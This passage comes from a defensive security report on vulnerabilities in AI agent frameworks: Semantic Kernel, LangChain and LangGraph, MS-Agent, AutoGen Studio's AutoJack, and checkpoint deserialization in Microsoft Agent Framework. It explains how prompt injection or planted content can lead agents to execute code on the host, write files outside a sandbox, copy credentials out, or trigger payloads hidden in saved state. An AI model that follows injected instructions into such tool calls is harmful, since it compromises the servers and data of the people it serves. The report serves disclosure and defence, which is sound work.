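| 12 March | The developers refine the in-memory filter again |
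| 7 May | Microsoft's researchers publish their account |

MITRE's copy of the CVE record gives the dates on which GitHub reserved the number and published the entry. The release date comes from Wiz, whose page is AI-generated, but it is consistent with the CVE record, which refers to version 1.39.4 as already available on 19 February. The later refinement appears in the project's list of code changes, which Morph (2026) mirrors. The patch was already 86 days old in May, though anyone who first read about the flaw then could easily assume that both were new.

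Sources disagree on the severity score because the CVE record gives 10, while Microsoft's listing gives 9.9. The listing also labels the flaw "Important", the second-highest level on Microsoft's scale, although the company's researchers call it critical. These differences should not affect the decision to upgrade, since both scores are based on the same ratings.

Public records contain no confirmed attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 20 February, and Microsoft rated exploitation as unlikely in its March listing. Wiz cites a statistical forecast of about a 0.09% chance of exploitation in the near future, but also reports that GitHub hosts a working exploit for version 1.39.0. In May, Microsoft offered the vulnerable hotel agent as a training exercise in which players try to take over the machine. These forecasts may therefore understate the risk to anyone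 who has not upgraded.

### A typed prompt and a planted document

In Microsoft's demonstration, a person typed a prompt that told the hotel agent to call search_hotels with a malicious value. A model running locally produced the call, Semantic Kernel evaluated the filter, and the Windows calculator opened on the same computer. Opening the calculator is a standard, harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run any program. On a real travel site, the program would have run on the server.

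The demonstration shows that a prompt in ordinary language can lead to a command running on the host. The researchers report no success rate, so it does not show how often a model would follow such a prompt. It also does not show an attack through a document or web page that the agent retrieves. Such content would meet their first condition, influence over the agent's inputs, but that is an inference from how agents work.

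The inference is strong. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a hotel's description. A guest searches for Paris, and the search returns the description as part of a normal result. If the model follows the instructions, it generates another search call with the attacker's value as the city. By default, Semantic Kernel runs this call too. The flawed filter treats the value the same whether it came from a guest or from a hotel's description.

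The indirect attack is less certain because it depends on two steps. The model has to follow instructions in a tool result, which the leading models in the tests by Hofer and colleagues rarely did. It must also copy the value accurately, because a missing character could leave a line that Python cannot run. However, the attacker can leave the description in place for months and needs only one success.

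### The same mistake in other frameworks

Frameworks ran model output as code long before the hotel agent. Language models used to be unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain had a component, LLMMathChain, that passed mathematical expressions to Python for an exact answer. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that prompt injection could make this component run arbitrary code in versions up to 0.0.131. The entry dates from April 2023, less than seven months after Willison named prompt injection. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, the component evaluated expressions with exec, which is similar to eval, and the flaw scored 9.8.

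LLMMathChain was easier to attack than the Semantic Kernel hotel search because it was designed to execute what the model wrote, so an attacker only had to change that output. The hotel search took a plain value, which meant an attacker had to break out of a piece of text before any code would run. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes the possible damage with a similar web application that solves maths problems by running code from a model. An attacker enters a problem worded so that the resulting code encrypts a connected database or sends back its contents.

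Researchers then built LLMSmith to search systematically for ways to execute code remotely in systems based on language models. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes it as a static analysis tool, meaning that it examines a program's source code without running it. The survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun reports 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks, with real exploits.

*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports earlier results, apparently from the same project. The researchers had by then found 12 remote code execution flaws in six frameworks, along with one that let an attacker read or write files. They had also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection. A third is a high proportion, but it would apply to applications in general only if the 51 were typical.

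Developers have kept making this mistake. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities to test how well language models can repair them. The collection also includes flaws in the wider software ecosystem around the models, so the total is not a count of this mistake alone.

MS-Agent is an agent framework from ModelScope, a platform for sharing AI models, and is unrelated to Microsoft. One of its tools runs shell commands after checking them against a default blocklist of text patterns. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers can bypass this blocklist and run any command with the agent's privileges (CVE-2026-2256).

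The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, warns that attackers can reach a shell tool through outside content. If a user asks the agent to analyse code or summarise a document, instructions in that material could lead the model to send a malicious command to the tool. The center considers text-pattern blocklists fragile because a shell accepts the same command in many forms, and it recommends strict allowlists and stronger isolation.

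The center contacted ModelScope on 15 January 2026 but had received neither a statement nor a patch when it published its note on 2 March. In the meantime, it advised people to run MS-Agent only where they could trust or check everything the agent would read. This is a severe restriction because the agent's work includes summarising other people's documents.

OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists versions up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected and gives the flaw a score of 6.5, based on ratings of low harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the CERT Coordination Center's account, in which an attacker could change system files, steal data and move on to other machines. An operator who reviews only flaws scored 7 or higher would miss this one, even though its effects resemble those of the Semantic Kernel flaw.

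### What typed parameters would have changed

The flaws in all three frameworks support the Microsoft researchers' rule that any argument a model can influence is attacker-controlled input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution.

Under this rule, a developer starts with the function's list of parameters. Each parameter limits what an attacker can send, but one that accepts any text sets almost no limit. The hotel agent's city parameter accepted any text, even though a travel site covers a known set of cities.

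If the developer had given the parameter a type that allows only those cities, like the three sizes in Microsoft's pizza example, the attacker's string would not have matched and the call would have failed before the filter was built. Numeric city IDs would have had the same effect. An injection could still make the agent search for hotels in the wrong city, but that is much less serious than losing control of the server.

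The restriction only works if ordinary code enforces it. The description that the orchestrator sends to the model also lists the permitted values, but a manipulated model can return a value that isn't on the list, so the program has to check the value when the call comes back.

Some parameters have to accept free text, such as a hotel's name, which can contain apostrophes and other punctuation. The developer can keep this text as data by comparing it directly with the field in each record. The text can then contain anything, because the program never interprets it as code. Semantic Kernel's older filters had an interface suited to this approach, since they received the field and the value separately.

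Narrower inputs can help with the other two tools as well, but at a greater cost in flexibility.

| Component | What the model supplies | What runs it | A narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel's in-memory search | A value for one field | Python's eval | A city from a fixed list, or text compared directly |
| LangChain's LLMMathChain | A mathematical expression | Python's exec | A calculator that accepts only numbers, operators and listed functions |
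| MS-Agent's shell tool | A complete command | The operating system's shell | Separate tools for particular tasks, each with typed parameters |

Such limits barely affect a calculator, because arithmetic requires only a small language, but they defeat much of the purpose of a shell tool, which people install so that the agent can do things nobody planned for. Checking the text of each command will not make a general shell safe, so if an agent needs one, its developer has to limit what the commands can reach. The CERT Coordination Center recommends running such agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or with the fewest permissions they need.

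Typed parameters also protect only the functions that a developer meant to expose to the model. CVE-2026-25592, the other Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft's researchers described, involved a file-writing function that the model should never have been able to call.

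## Functions and local services exposed to the agent by mistake

CVE-2026-25592 was a vulnerability in SessionsPythonPlugin, which Microsoft built as a safety measure. The plugin lets an agent run Python code outside the host machine, where the agent's own process runs.

Suppose a user gives an agent a table of expenses and asks for a chart. The model writes a short script and calls the plugin's ExecuteCode function. Semantic Kernel sends the script to Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a Microsoft cloud service that runs it in a sandbox with its own file system. If an injection has led the model to write a harmful script, the script can damage files in the sandbox but cannot touch the host.

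The agent still has to move the table into the sandbox and the chart out of it, so the plugin has an upload function and a download function. Both run on the host because only a program there can read and write the host's files. The sandbox therefore confines the script but not these two functions, and its protection depends on who can call them and with what arguments.

### From the sandbox to the host

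According to Microsoft's researchers, the download function in the .NET version accidentally carried the attribute that marks functions the model may call. Semantic Kernel therefore described the function to the model, including a parameter for the path on the host where it would save the file. The function did not check this path or limit it to certain folders.

The software interpreted every argument correctly in this case, unlike in the hotel agent's flaw, where a search value was run as code. The function saved a file to whatever path its caller specified, which is reasonable when the caller is the developer's own program. It became a sink for untrusted input when the model could choose the path.

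The researchers' attack takes two calls. First, an injected prompt leads the model to call ExecuteCode with code that creates a malicious script inside the sandbox, where the script cannot affect the host. The prompt then leads the model to download the script to the host's Windows Startup folder. Windows runs the script on the host the next time a user signs in.

Microsoft calls this a sandbox escape, although the attacker never breaks the isolation. The agent transfers the file out of the sandbox through a function designed for that purpose. The request for a chart also makes the agent run code and then download the result, so only the path distinguishes the attack, and a log that records only function names would not reveal it.

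This demonstration depends on someone signing in, which may rarely happen on a server. But an attacker who can write files anywhere has other options. For example, Miggo points out that overwriting system or application files could also lead to remote code execution.

### From the host to the sandbox

The upload function had the reverse problem in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injection could make the model copy a private file into the sandbox. Microsoft gives credentials and SSH keys as examples.

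An attacker still has to get the file out of the sandbox. The model can run code there that prints the file, which adds its contents to the context, and any tool that communicates externally can then send them out. If the sandbox has internet access, the code could send the file directly. The upload function therefore gave agents access to private data, one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, when their developers may have thought the agents had no such access.

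### The two parts of the fix

In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the attribute from the download function, so Semantic Kernel no longer describes the function to the model or runs it at the model's request. This stops the attack at its second call, even if the injection works on the model.

The other part of the fix protects developers who call the function from their own code. For instance, a developer might take the file name from the model's answer, which would again give an attacker some control over the path. The function now converts the path to its full, absolute form and then checks it against an allowlist of directories. If it checked the path before converting it, it could approve one that begins in a permitted directory but then leads back up and out of it.

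Uploads received similar checks. Miggo's analysis of the patch indicates that a developer has to enable uploads, through a setting with the word "Dangerous" in its name, and list the permitted directories. Microsoft describes the checks as "opt-in", which could instead mean that uploads remain unrestricted until a developer turns the checks on. If Miggo is right, upgrading safely blocks uploads by default, but an application that depends on them stops working until a developer configures them.

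That decision still matters. If a developer permits the folder that holds the application's own program files, a download could replace them.

MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) gives a workaround for teams that could not upgrade at once. The developer writes a function invocation filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs before each function call, to block any upload or download whose path is not on an allowlist. The model can still call the function, so the protection depends on how well each developer writes the filter.

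### Which versions are affected

The official notices gave different versions as the fix. *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, shows that the 6 February notice listed 1.70.0 as the fixed version. By 18 February, MITRE's record listed 1.71.0 instead. *Microsoft.SemanticKernel 1.82.0*, a page on NuGet, the main package site for .NET, dates version 1.71.0 to 16 February. So anyone who read the first notice and installed 1.70.0 was still vulnerable, and there seems to have been no fixed release for about ten days after that notice.

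Microsoft's checklist for this flaw lists .NET versions older than 1.71.0 as affected and does not mention Python. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists the Python package as affected up to version 1.39.2, which fits the researchers' remark that the upload problem existed in both the .NET and Python versions. OSV published this entry on 29 June, almost five months after the first notice, and its title still refers only to .NET.

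A Python team that did not use the in-memory vector store could therefore have read Microsoft's post in May and concluded that neither flaw affected it. Version 1.39.4 is the one to install because it fixes both flaws, while 1.39.3 fixes only the upload problem.

CISA recorded no exploitation as of 9 February. Operators can check for earlier break-ins by looking for files that the agent's process wrote to unexpected places, especially Startup folders. File theft is harder to detect because an upload to the sandbox leaves nothing new on the host's disk.

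### The claim that the patch can be bypassed

On 25 April 2026, an independent security researcher claimed that attackers could get around the patch. Ponte (2026) reports in *The Orchestration Trust Gap* that six methods all worked on version 1.48.0 of Semantic Kernel for .NET. He adds that Microsoft Agent Framework 1.0 has the same weakness and rates the problem 10 out of 10.

The version numbers undermine the claim. Ponte mainly targeted versions 1.47.0 and 1.48.0 of the *Microsoft.SemanticKernel* package, which NuGet dates to 17 and 29 April 2025. Microsoft did not release the patch until version 1.71.0, in February 2026, so a successful attack on either earlier version cannot show that the patch fails. Ponte's timeline dates the release of 1.48.0 to 21 April 2026, almost a year later than NuGet does.

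In another version of the paper, Ponte accuses Microsoft of backdating some of its code changes. This is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the NuGet listing with the 2025 dates is an old copy whose newest entry is version 1.51.0, from May 2025. The two versions also differ on which code change contained a hidden fix. One cites a change whose title concerns the Google client, and the other cites a change to how the software handles file names. Both changes were to the software's Python version, although the paper is about .NET.

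Ponte also seems to have tested the wrong defence. The code he presents as Microsoft's remedy is a function invocation filter that searches text arguments for suspicious characters. MITRE's record lists a filter only as a workaround, and recommends an allowlist of paths instead of a search for bad characters. A weakness in Ponte's example filter is little evidence about the patch, which stopped the model from calling the download function.

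One of his five recordings is harder to dismiss. Ponte labels it as version 1.74.0, which was released on 20 March 2026 according to NuGet, after the patch. He says it shows a model overwriting the application's source code in response to a typed prompt, but his summary does not name the function that wrote the file. If the test program supplied its own file-writing function, the recording shows that a model can misuse a function that a developer gave it, which is unrelated to the patch. To bypass the patch, the attack would have to reach the plugin's own download function or get past its path checks.

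The evidence that Agent Framework is vulnerable is weaker still. Ponte infers that it is because he believes it uses the same underlying components as Semantic Kernel, but all five recordings show Semantic Kernel. In three of them, he called the functions directly, without a model.

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly. Ponte says he reported his findings to the Microsoft Security Response Center on 24 March, and that it closed the case on 8 April as "Developer Error". He says it did not consider the framework responsible for sanitising tool calls. Twelve days after his paper, Microsoft's researchers published their own account of the flaw, which describes it as fixed and does not mention his claim.

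Positive Technologies' *Bypassing the CVE-2026-25592 Patch in Microsoft Semantic Kernel* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, repeats the claim but does not confirm it, since it reports no test. It credits three researchers, none of them Ponte. They probably found the original flaw, because one of the names matches the account from which Microsoft distributes its hotel agent exercise.

The bypass is therefore unconfirmed, and most of the evidence for it comes from versions that never had the patch. Ponte's broader complaint is stronger, because Semantic Kernel still runs a model's function calls automatically by default, and the fix to one plugin does not protect a file-writing function that a developer writes and exposes. He also cites a change that introduced a deny-by-default list of directories for a separate document plugin, which Microsoft labelled as breaking existing behaviour.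 This suggests Microsoft also saw a need for tighter limits outside SessionsPythonPlugin.

### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft's researchers described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, which is a graphical interface for building and testing AutoGen agents. The exposed component this time was a network service on the developer's computer. No one had given the service to the agent as a tool, but the agent reached it by opening a web page.

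AutoGen Studio can connect agents to MCP servers. Some of these are small programs that run on the developer's computer, so AutoGen Studio needs a way to start them. In the affected code, it did this through a local service that accepted WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can exchange messages. Each connection request described the program to start. Three weaknesses let a hostile web page use this service.

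The first was in the check on where a request came from. When JavaScript on a web page opens a WebSocket, the browser adds an Origin header identifying the site that served the page. AutoGen Studio accepted only "localhost" and 127.0.0.1, which both refer to the computer itself. If a developer opened a hostile site in an ordinary browser, the header would contain that site's address and AutoGen Studio would refuse the connection.

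Microsoft gives an incomplete explanation for its claim that the check fails when the browser belongs to an agent on the same machine. It argues that anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity", but it also describes the origin as whatever site the agent has visited, so a page from a remote site should still fail the check. The researchers ran their demonstration on a single workstation and do not explain how such a page would pass. Their argument is stronger for agents that can run scripts, which they also mention, because a script does not have to follow a browser's rules and can report a false origin.

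The MCP service also lacked a login check. AutoGen Studio has a shared component that checks logins before requests reach individual services. Its developers exempted the MCP service because WebSocket connections need different handling. They expected the service to do its own check, but no one wrote one. AutoGen Studio supports three login systems, and turning on any of them protected the rest of the interface but left the MCP service open. A developer who had set up a login could reasonably assume that it covered the whole application.

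Finally, AutoGen Studio ran whatever program the request named. The program was supposed to be an MCP server, but there was no allowlist, so the request could name the operating system's command shell instead.

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built an agent that summarises web pages using AutoGen's browsing tool. The developer runs it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio and gives it the address of a hostile page. The agent opens the page, and JavaScript there connects to the MCP service. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio starts the Windows calculator. Any other program would have run the same way, with the permissions of the developer's account.

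The model only had to open the page to set off the attack, even if it ignored every instruction there, because the page's JavaScript made the connection. An attacker could use prompt injection to send an agent to the page, perhaps through a comment on a news site, but a user could also supply the address. Digital Magazin, a German technology site, warns against reducing AutoJack to a prompt injection bug.

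### Why localhost stops being a trust boundary

Developers often don't require a login for local services because only programs on the same computer can connect to them, and they assume those programs act for the user. Web browsers already made this assumption less safe, since they run code from every site the user visits. The usual defense was to check the origin of each request.

A browsing agent makes local connections much harder to trust. It may open pages that no person chose, at times when no one is watching, and some agents can also run code with the same network access as an ordinary program. A local connection then shows which computer a request came from, but not whose instructions led to it. Microsoft describes the agent as a confused deputy because whoever wrote a web page can use the agent to send requests from the developer's computer.

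Microsoft expects to find the same pattern in other tools, where a powerful local service relies for protection on requests being local and an agent on the same computer opens arbitrary pages. It says debugging interfaces, code executors and development databases need a login even when only local programs can reach them.

These services are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the agent's configuration. A team that reviewed the summarising agent would have found only a browsing tool and nothing that could start a program. The team would also have had to check every other program listening for connections on the developer's computer, including those whose developers never expected an agent to run beside them.

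Microsoft recommends that local services authenticate every request and start only programs on an allowlist. It also advises developers to run a browsing agent under a separate user account, or in a container or virtual machine, so that the agent does not share their access.

### The fix in AutoGen Studio

The maintainers changed AutoGen Studio so that it no longer accepts a description of the program in the WebSocket request. The client must first submit the description in a separate request, and AutoGen Studio stores it under a random identifier. When the WebSocket request arrives, AutoGen Studio looks up the identifier, removes the stored entry and refuses any identifier it does not recognise. A hostile page can therefore no longer start a program just by opening a connection.

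The maintainers also extended the login check to the MCP service, which had been exempt. This does not help a developer who runs AutoGen Studio without a login. Microsoft recommends an allowlist of programs to other developers but does not list one among the changes.

Microsoft still treats AutoGen Studio as a research prototype. It tells developers to run the tool in isolation and to keep it off any machine where a browsing agent handles untrusted content. It also suggests putting a server in front of AutoGen Studio that requires a login on every path, so that the service is not exposed again if AutoGen Studio's own login check later exempts a path.

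### Whether the affected code reached PyPI

Most Python developers install packages from PyPI, a public repository. Microsoft says the affected code was never in a PyPI release, so the attack could only have worked against people who built AutoGen Studio from its source code during development. Its researchers downloaded version 0.4.2.2, the current release at the time, searched all 55 Python files and found no trace of the MCP service.

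Digital Magazin agrees about 0.4.2.2 but reports that two pre-release builds, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, did contain the service. Microsoft writes that the code "never shipped in a published package", which would rule out pre-release builds on PyPI too. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft meant only stable releases, since Python's installer normally skips pre-release builds unless the user asks for one.

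Another passage in Microsoft's post gives the magazine some support. Microsoft quotes the code that exempted the MCP service from the login check and says the code comes from "the version on PyPI". That version cannot be 0.4.2.2, because the quoted code contains the service's path, and the researchers searched 0.4.2.2 for that path without finding it. Either Microsoft misstated the source, or another version on PyPI contained at least part of the affected code.

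The question remains open because Microsoft reports checking only one version, and Digital Magazin does not describe an inspection of the two builds. According to both, the stable package was safe from this attack. Anyone who has one of the pre-release builds should remove it, and anyone who builds from source should use commit b047730 or later.

Microsoft warns that software inventories can miss Python packages, so old copies of AutoGen Studio may be hard to find. The company suggests also searching records of running programs. If AutoGen Studio unexpectedly started a command shell, that would be a reason to treat the computer as compromised and replace any credentials stored on it.

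### Tools that run without the model

Filters that look for injected text offer only partial protection against AutoJack. Microsoft says its filter, Prompt Shields, might catch text that sends an agent to a hostile page, but does not intercept the JavaScript that runs once the page is open. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported flaws, already patched, in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. These flaws let tools run without a model turn, so defences around the model had nothing to inspect.

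## When saved agent state carries the attack

An agent's saved history is one place where an attacker can leave a tool call that no model wrote. Strands, an open-source agent framework from AWS, checks the latest message in a conversation before it calls the model. If that message contains a tool call, Strands skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News found that this shortcut was still in the Python code on 5 August 2026. An April proposal would have removed it, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it.

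An attacker can use the shortcut only if the application lets outsiders submit structured messages or change the stored history. A text-only chat box would not be enough. The forged call can do no more than the agent's existing tools allow. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a more serious problem in other frameworks, where loading saved data could run an attacker's code or expose the server's secrets.

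### Why orchestrators save state

Many orchestrators save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state from which a session can resume. Some agents run for hours or wait overnight for a person to approve a step, and any work kept only in memory would be lost if the program stopped. A user can also rewind to an earlier checkpoint, such as when the agent went wrong halfway through a task.

LangGraph, a framework from the makers of LangChain, saves a checkpoint at every step. A component called a checkpointer writes the agent's state to a database, along with details such as the user's ID and the step number.

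An outsider with no access to this database can influence what it contains, because the developers' program saves what the agent has read and done, including hotel reviews, emails and the tool calls that the model wrote after reading them. Developers can easily come to trust the database anyway, since only their own program writes to it.

### How loading a record can run code

In memory, a message is an object, which combines data with code that can act on it. A database can't store the object as it is, so the framework first converts it into text or bytes, a step called serialization. In deserialization, the framework reads the stored text or bytes and rebuilds the object.

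The simplest formats store only numbers, text, lists and dictionaries (sets of named values). An attacker who alters such a record can plant false information, but reading the record does not run any code. To restore a message as a message object, frameworks often also store the name of its class, the code that defines that kind of object. When the framework loads the record, it finds the class by name and runs the code that sets up a new object.

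An attacker who can write the class name can therefore choose which setup code runs and what values it receives. Some classes open files or connect to other computers as soon as a program creates them. A poorly written loader may even call any function the record names, which amounts to remote code execution. Security researchers call this unsafe or insecure deserialization, and the problem is much older than language models.

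A framework can prevent this attack by storing only plain data or by letting the loader rebuild only classes on an allowlist. It also has to make sure that outside data never looks like one of its own serialized objects.

### A payload that waits for another user

Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented a flaw of this kind in Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to Semantic Kernel, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which draws on The Register's report of the talk, describes an attack involving two users. The first gives the agent content containing an injection, which places a malicious payload in the checkpoint data. The payload stays inactive until a second user rewinds a session and the framework deserializes the saved state. It can then run on the server.

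This delay makes the attack hard to stop and trace. An injection filter could catch the first user's content, but the second user only makes an ordinary request to go back a step. Logs from the time of the attack would point to the second user, who did nothing wrong. The attacker may have left long before, and restoring the database from a backup could bring the payload back.

The payload also gains access, because it arrives through one user's conversation but runs inside the server's process. It can probably reach whatever that process can, including other people's data. For one user to attack another this way, they must share a session or a checkpoint store. Giving each user a separate store reduces the exposure, but an attacker could still plant a payload through a document that the victim's agent reads.

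Microsoft told The Register that it had hardened the framework against the attack and paid a $10,000 bounty. It issued no CVE because the framework was not yet generally available when Check Point reported the flaw. Check Point therefore reported it before April 2026, when version 1.0 came out. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, suggests that the fix also came before general availability, but the article appears to be machine-written and gives no version number.

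In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal said that most vendors in the project only had to add a missing check or correct a calculation, but Microsoft decided to rework its whole serialization system. He mentioned pickle, Python's own serialization format, but didn't make clear whether Microsoft had moved to it or away from it. This matters because pickle can run code when a program loads untrusted data. Teams that use Agent Framework should find out which format their version uses and who can write to its checkpoints.

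Microsoft's reason for issuing no CVE is understandable, since companies often treat previews as unfinished software. But Microsoft released this preview publicly in October 2025, so some teams may have built on it, and they have no official list of affected versions to check. The cautious course is to upgrade to a current release and discard any checkpoints from the preview.

### LangGrinch

LangChain had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68664, which researchers nicknamed LangGrinch. In LangChain's serialization format, a reserved key named "lc" marks a dictionary as one of LangChain's own objects. According to Microsoft's security researchers, LangChain trusted this mark whenever it loaded data. But the two functions that saved data, dumps() and dumpd(), did not check whether a user's dictionary contained the key. If it did, LangChain saved the dictionary unchanged and later rebuilt it as a trusted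 object.

This flaw had a similar cause to the hotel agent's, but a key in an untrusted dictionary turned the data into an object rather than into code.

The attacker's dictionary can reach LangChain through the model. Tal described an attack in which someone asks an agent to call a tool with certain arguments. Because arguments are structured data, they can include a dictionary with the reserved key. The request can look innocent, so a filter for prompt injection may let it through. LangChain stores the tool call in the agent's memory, and the attack succeeds when LangChain next saves and loads that memory. This works whatever tools the agent has, even if they are all harmless.

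Tal did not name the CVE, but his description matches LangGrinch. In his example, a user types the request, but a web page or an email could be used to try to make the model produce the same tool call. This would be less reliable because the model would have to follow instructions in outside content and copy the dictionary exactly.

Check Point's researchers differ on how much damage the flaw allows. Tal called the LangChain attack remote code execution, but Porat (2026) writes in *From SQLi to RCE* that the route in the LangGrinch research does not lead to code execution. Microsoft's list of effects is closer to Porat's view, saying that an attacker could read secrets from environment variables, make LangChain create objects it should not, and trigger whatever those objects do when they start up. Porat's written account is probably the better guide, because Tal was summarising several flaws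 aloud. Even without code execution, the flaw scored 9.3, and environment variables often hold the passwords and API keys that a server uses to reach other systems.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its langchain-core package. Because the cause was missing escaping, the fix has to mark any outside dictionary that contains the reserved key as plain data when LangChain saves it, so that it loads as an ordinary dictionary.

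Escaping protects only new records, though. A malicious dictionary saved by an older version still looks like a genuine LangChain object after the upgrade, and it remains dangerous unless the loader also refuses to rebuild unexpected classes. A team that upgraded late should therefore treat its older saved state as untrusted.

Microsoft suggests looking for LangChain processes that read sensitive environment variables or make unexpected network connections just after an exchange with a model. This helps when the program loads the data immediately. If the data sits in storage for a month, the suspicious activity comes a month after the exchange that planted the data, and someone who checks only the minutes after each model call could miss the link between them.

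### The LangGraph chain

Check Point reported three flaws in LangGraph to its developers on 19 November 2025. Porat combined two of them into an attack that runs code on the server. The attack requires a filter that the user controls, but not prompt injection or a mistake by a model.

LangGraph's get_state_history() function returns an agent's earlier checkpoints. A developer might use it to build a page where users browse their past sessions. It accepts an optional filter of keys and values, so a filter with the key "user_id" and the value "alice" returns the checkpoints from Alice's sessions.

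When the application used a SQLite database, the checkpointer turned the filter into an SQL query, using parameters for the values but copying the keys directly into the query text. If an application accepted a whole filter from a user, that user could write a key that changed the query (CVE-2025-67644).

The changed query could add a fake row to the results. LangGraph treated this row as a saved checkpoint and deserialized its contents, which led to the second flaw (CVE-2026-28277). LangGraph stored checkpoints in MessagePack (msgpack), a compact format that lets developers define their own data types. LangGraph's code for these types could import a Python module named in the data and call one of its functions with an argument also taken from the data. An attacker who created the fake row could therefore run commands on the server.

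The attacker plants and triggers this payload in a single request, unlike in the Agent Framework attack. The false checkpoint exists only in the query's results, not in the database, so an investigator would find nothing wrong with the stored checkpoints and would need records of the requests.

An attacker could still get in through prompt injection if a developer let the model write the filter, perhaps through a tool that searches past sessions. The model's arguments would then reach the faulty query, much as the city name did in Semantic Kernel. This is a possible variation on the attack that Porat describes, since that account covers only filters from users.

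The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, is the same kind of injection in the checkpointer for Redis, another database. Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite, but Check Point also lists Redis deployments as exposed to the chain. LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's managed cloud service, uses PostgreSQL and is not affected. Teams that run LangGraph themselves with SQLite or Redis are at risk if they let users control the history filter.

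| Flaw | Affected part | Fixed in | Release date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Redis checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Msgpack deserialization | langgraph 1.0.10 and langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

Porat gives two fixed versions for the msgpack flaw because LangGraph comes in several packages with separate version numbers. The date in the table is for langgraph-checkpoint. Upgrading one package may not upgrade the other, so operators should check both.

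LangChain's team fixed the SQLite flaw within three weeks, which was enough to stop attackers from chaining it with the msgpack flaw. The msgpack fix came 12 weeks later. That order made sense because an attacker cannot use the msgpack flaw without first getting data into the results that LangGraph loads. But an attacker who can change saved state another way, such as with a stolen database password, could still use an unpatched loader to move from the database to the agent's server.

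The researchers also found that the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers copied some numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into SQL queries. The code labelled these values as integers, but Python does not enforce such labels when a program runs, so a caller could supply text instead. LangChain changed the queries to pass the numbers separately from the SQL text.

According to Check Point, an attacker who runs code on a LangGraph server can get the agent's API keys, every past conversation, customer records in connected systems and a route into the company's internal network. Self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in login, so Check Point advises teams to put it behind a server that requires one. A login would keep strangers out, but anyone with an account could still send a malicious filter to an unpatched system.

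### Eleven flaws in six frameworks

The Black Hat talk covered 11 vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. Rousseau (2026) listed Semantic Kernel when previewing the talk in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, but later accounts do not include it among the six frameworks. The talk is therefore not evidence that Semantic Kernel had the same checkpoint flaw as its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

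The flaws were familiar types. Besides unsafe deserialization, they included path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is meant to use; server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them; and use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Tal told Claroty that developers had known how to deal with such mistakes for 20 years.

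One flaw was in how CrewAI reads PDF files. Its developers called a library function to extract a document's text. According to Tal, they probably did not realise that the function also processed images, fonts and compressed data, using a vulnerable parser dating from 2005. An attacker could therefore put the attack in the file itself, and an agent would trigger it by opening the document. As with AutoJack's hostile web page, the attack would work even if the model ignored every instruction in the text.

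The dispute with Google concerned a development assistant built into ADK. Callahan reports that anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could use it without a login, and that it was missing from ADK's list of applications. One of ADK's deployment commands also put it on the internet. The assistant could write Python files, which ran when the program imported them and could expose API keys and cloud credentials.

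Google initially refused to call this a bug, according to Callahan. It later made a partial fix and paid $3,133.70. *The Runtime Is the Bug* gives a similar account based on The Register's report, but its author could not find a Google advisory confirming every part of the story, so Google's reasons for refusing are unknown. A company could reasonably argue that a development tool is not meant for public servers, but the argument is weak if its own deployment command puts the tool there.

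Both accounts state that Google's flaw had no CVE in early August, but this may be wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-4810 Detail* describes code injection and missing authentication in ADK, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* (2026) shows that Google Cloud assigned the CVE number and that the record appeared on 13 April, almost four months before the talk. The description closely matches Check Point's finding, including the cloud service involved, but it could be a separate flaw in the same software.

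The record also gives version 1.28.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. ADK users can avoid this uncertainty by installing version 2.7.0 or later, which they need anyway because of a newer flaw. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) lists that flaw as CVE-2026-79696, published on 9 September with a score of 10. An attacker without a login can run code by having ADK's web interface replay a crafted test session. The flaw affects versions from 2.0.0 onward but before 2.7.0, on systems where the testing tool pytest is installed. The flaw's title gives the cause as an incomplete denylist, or blocklist, so Google's developers seem to have made the same kind of mistake as Semantic Kernel's.

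### What a list of CVEs leaves out

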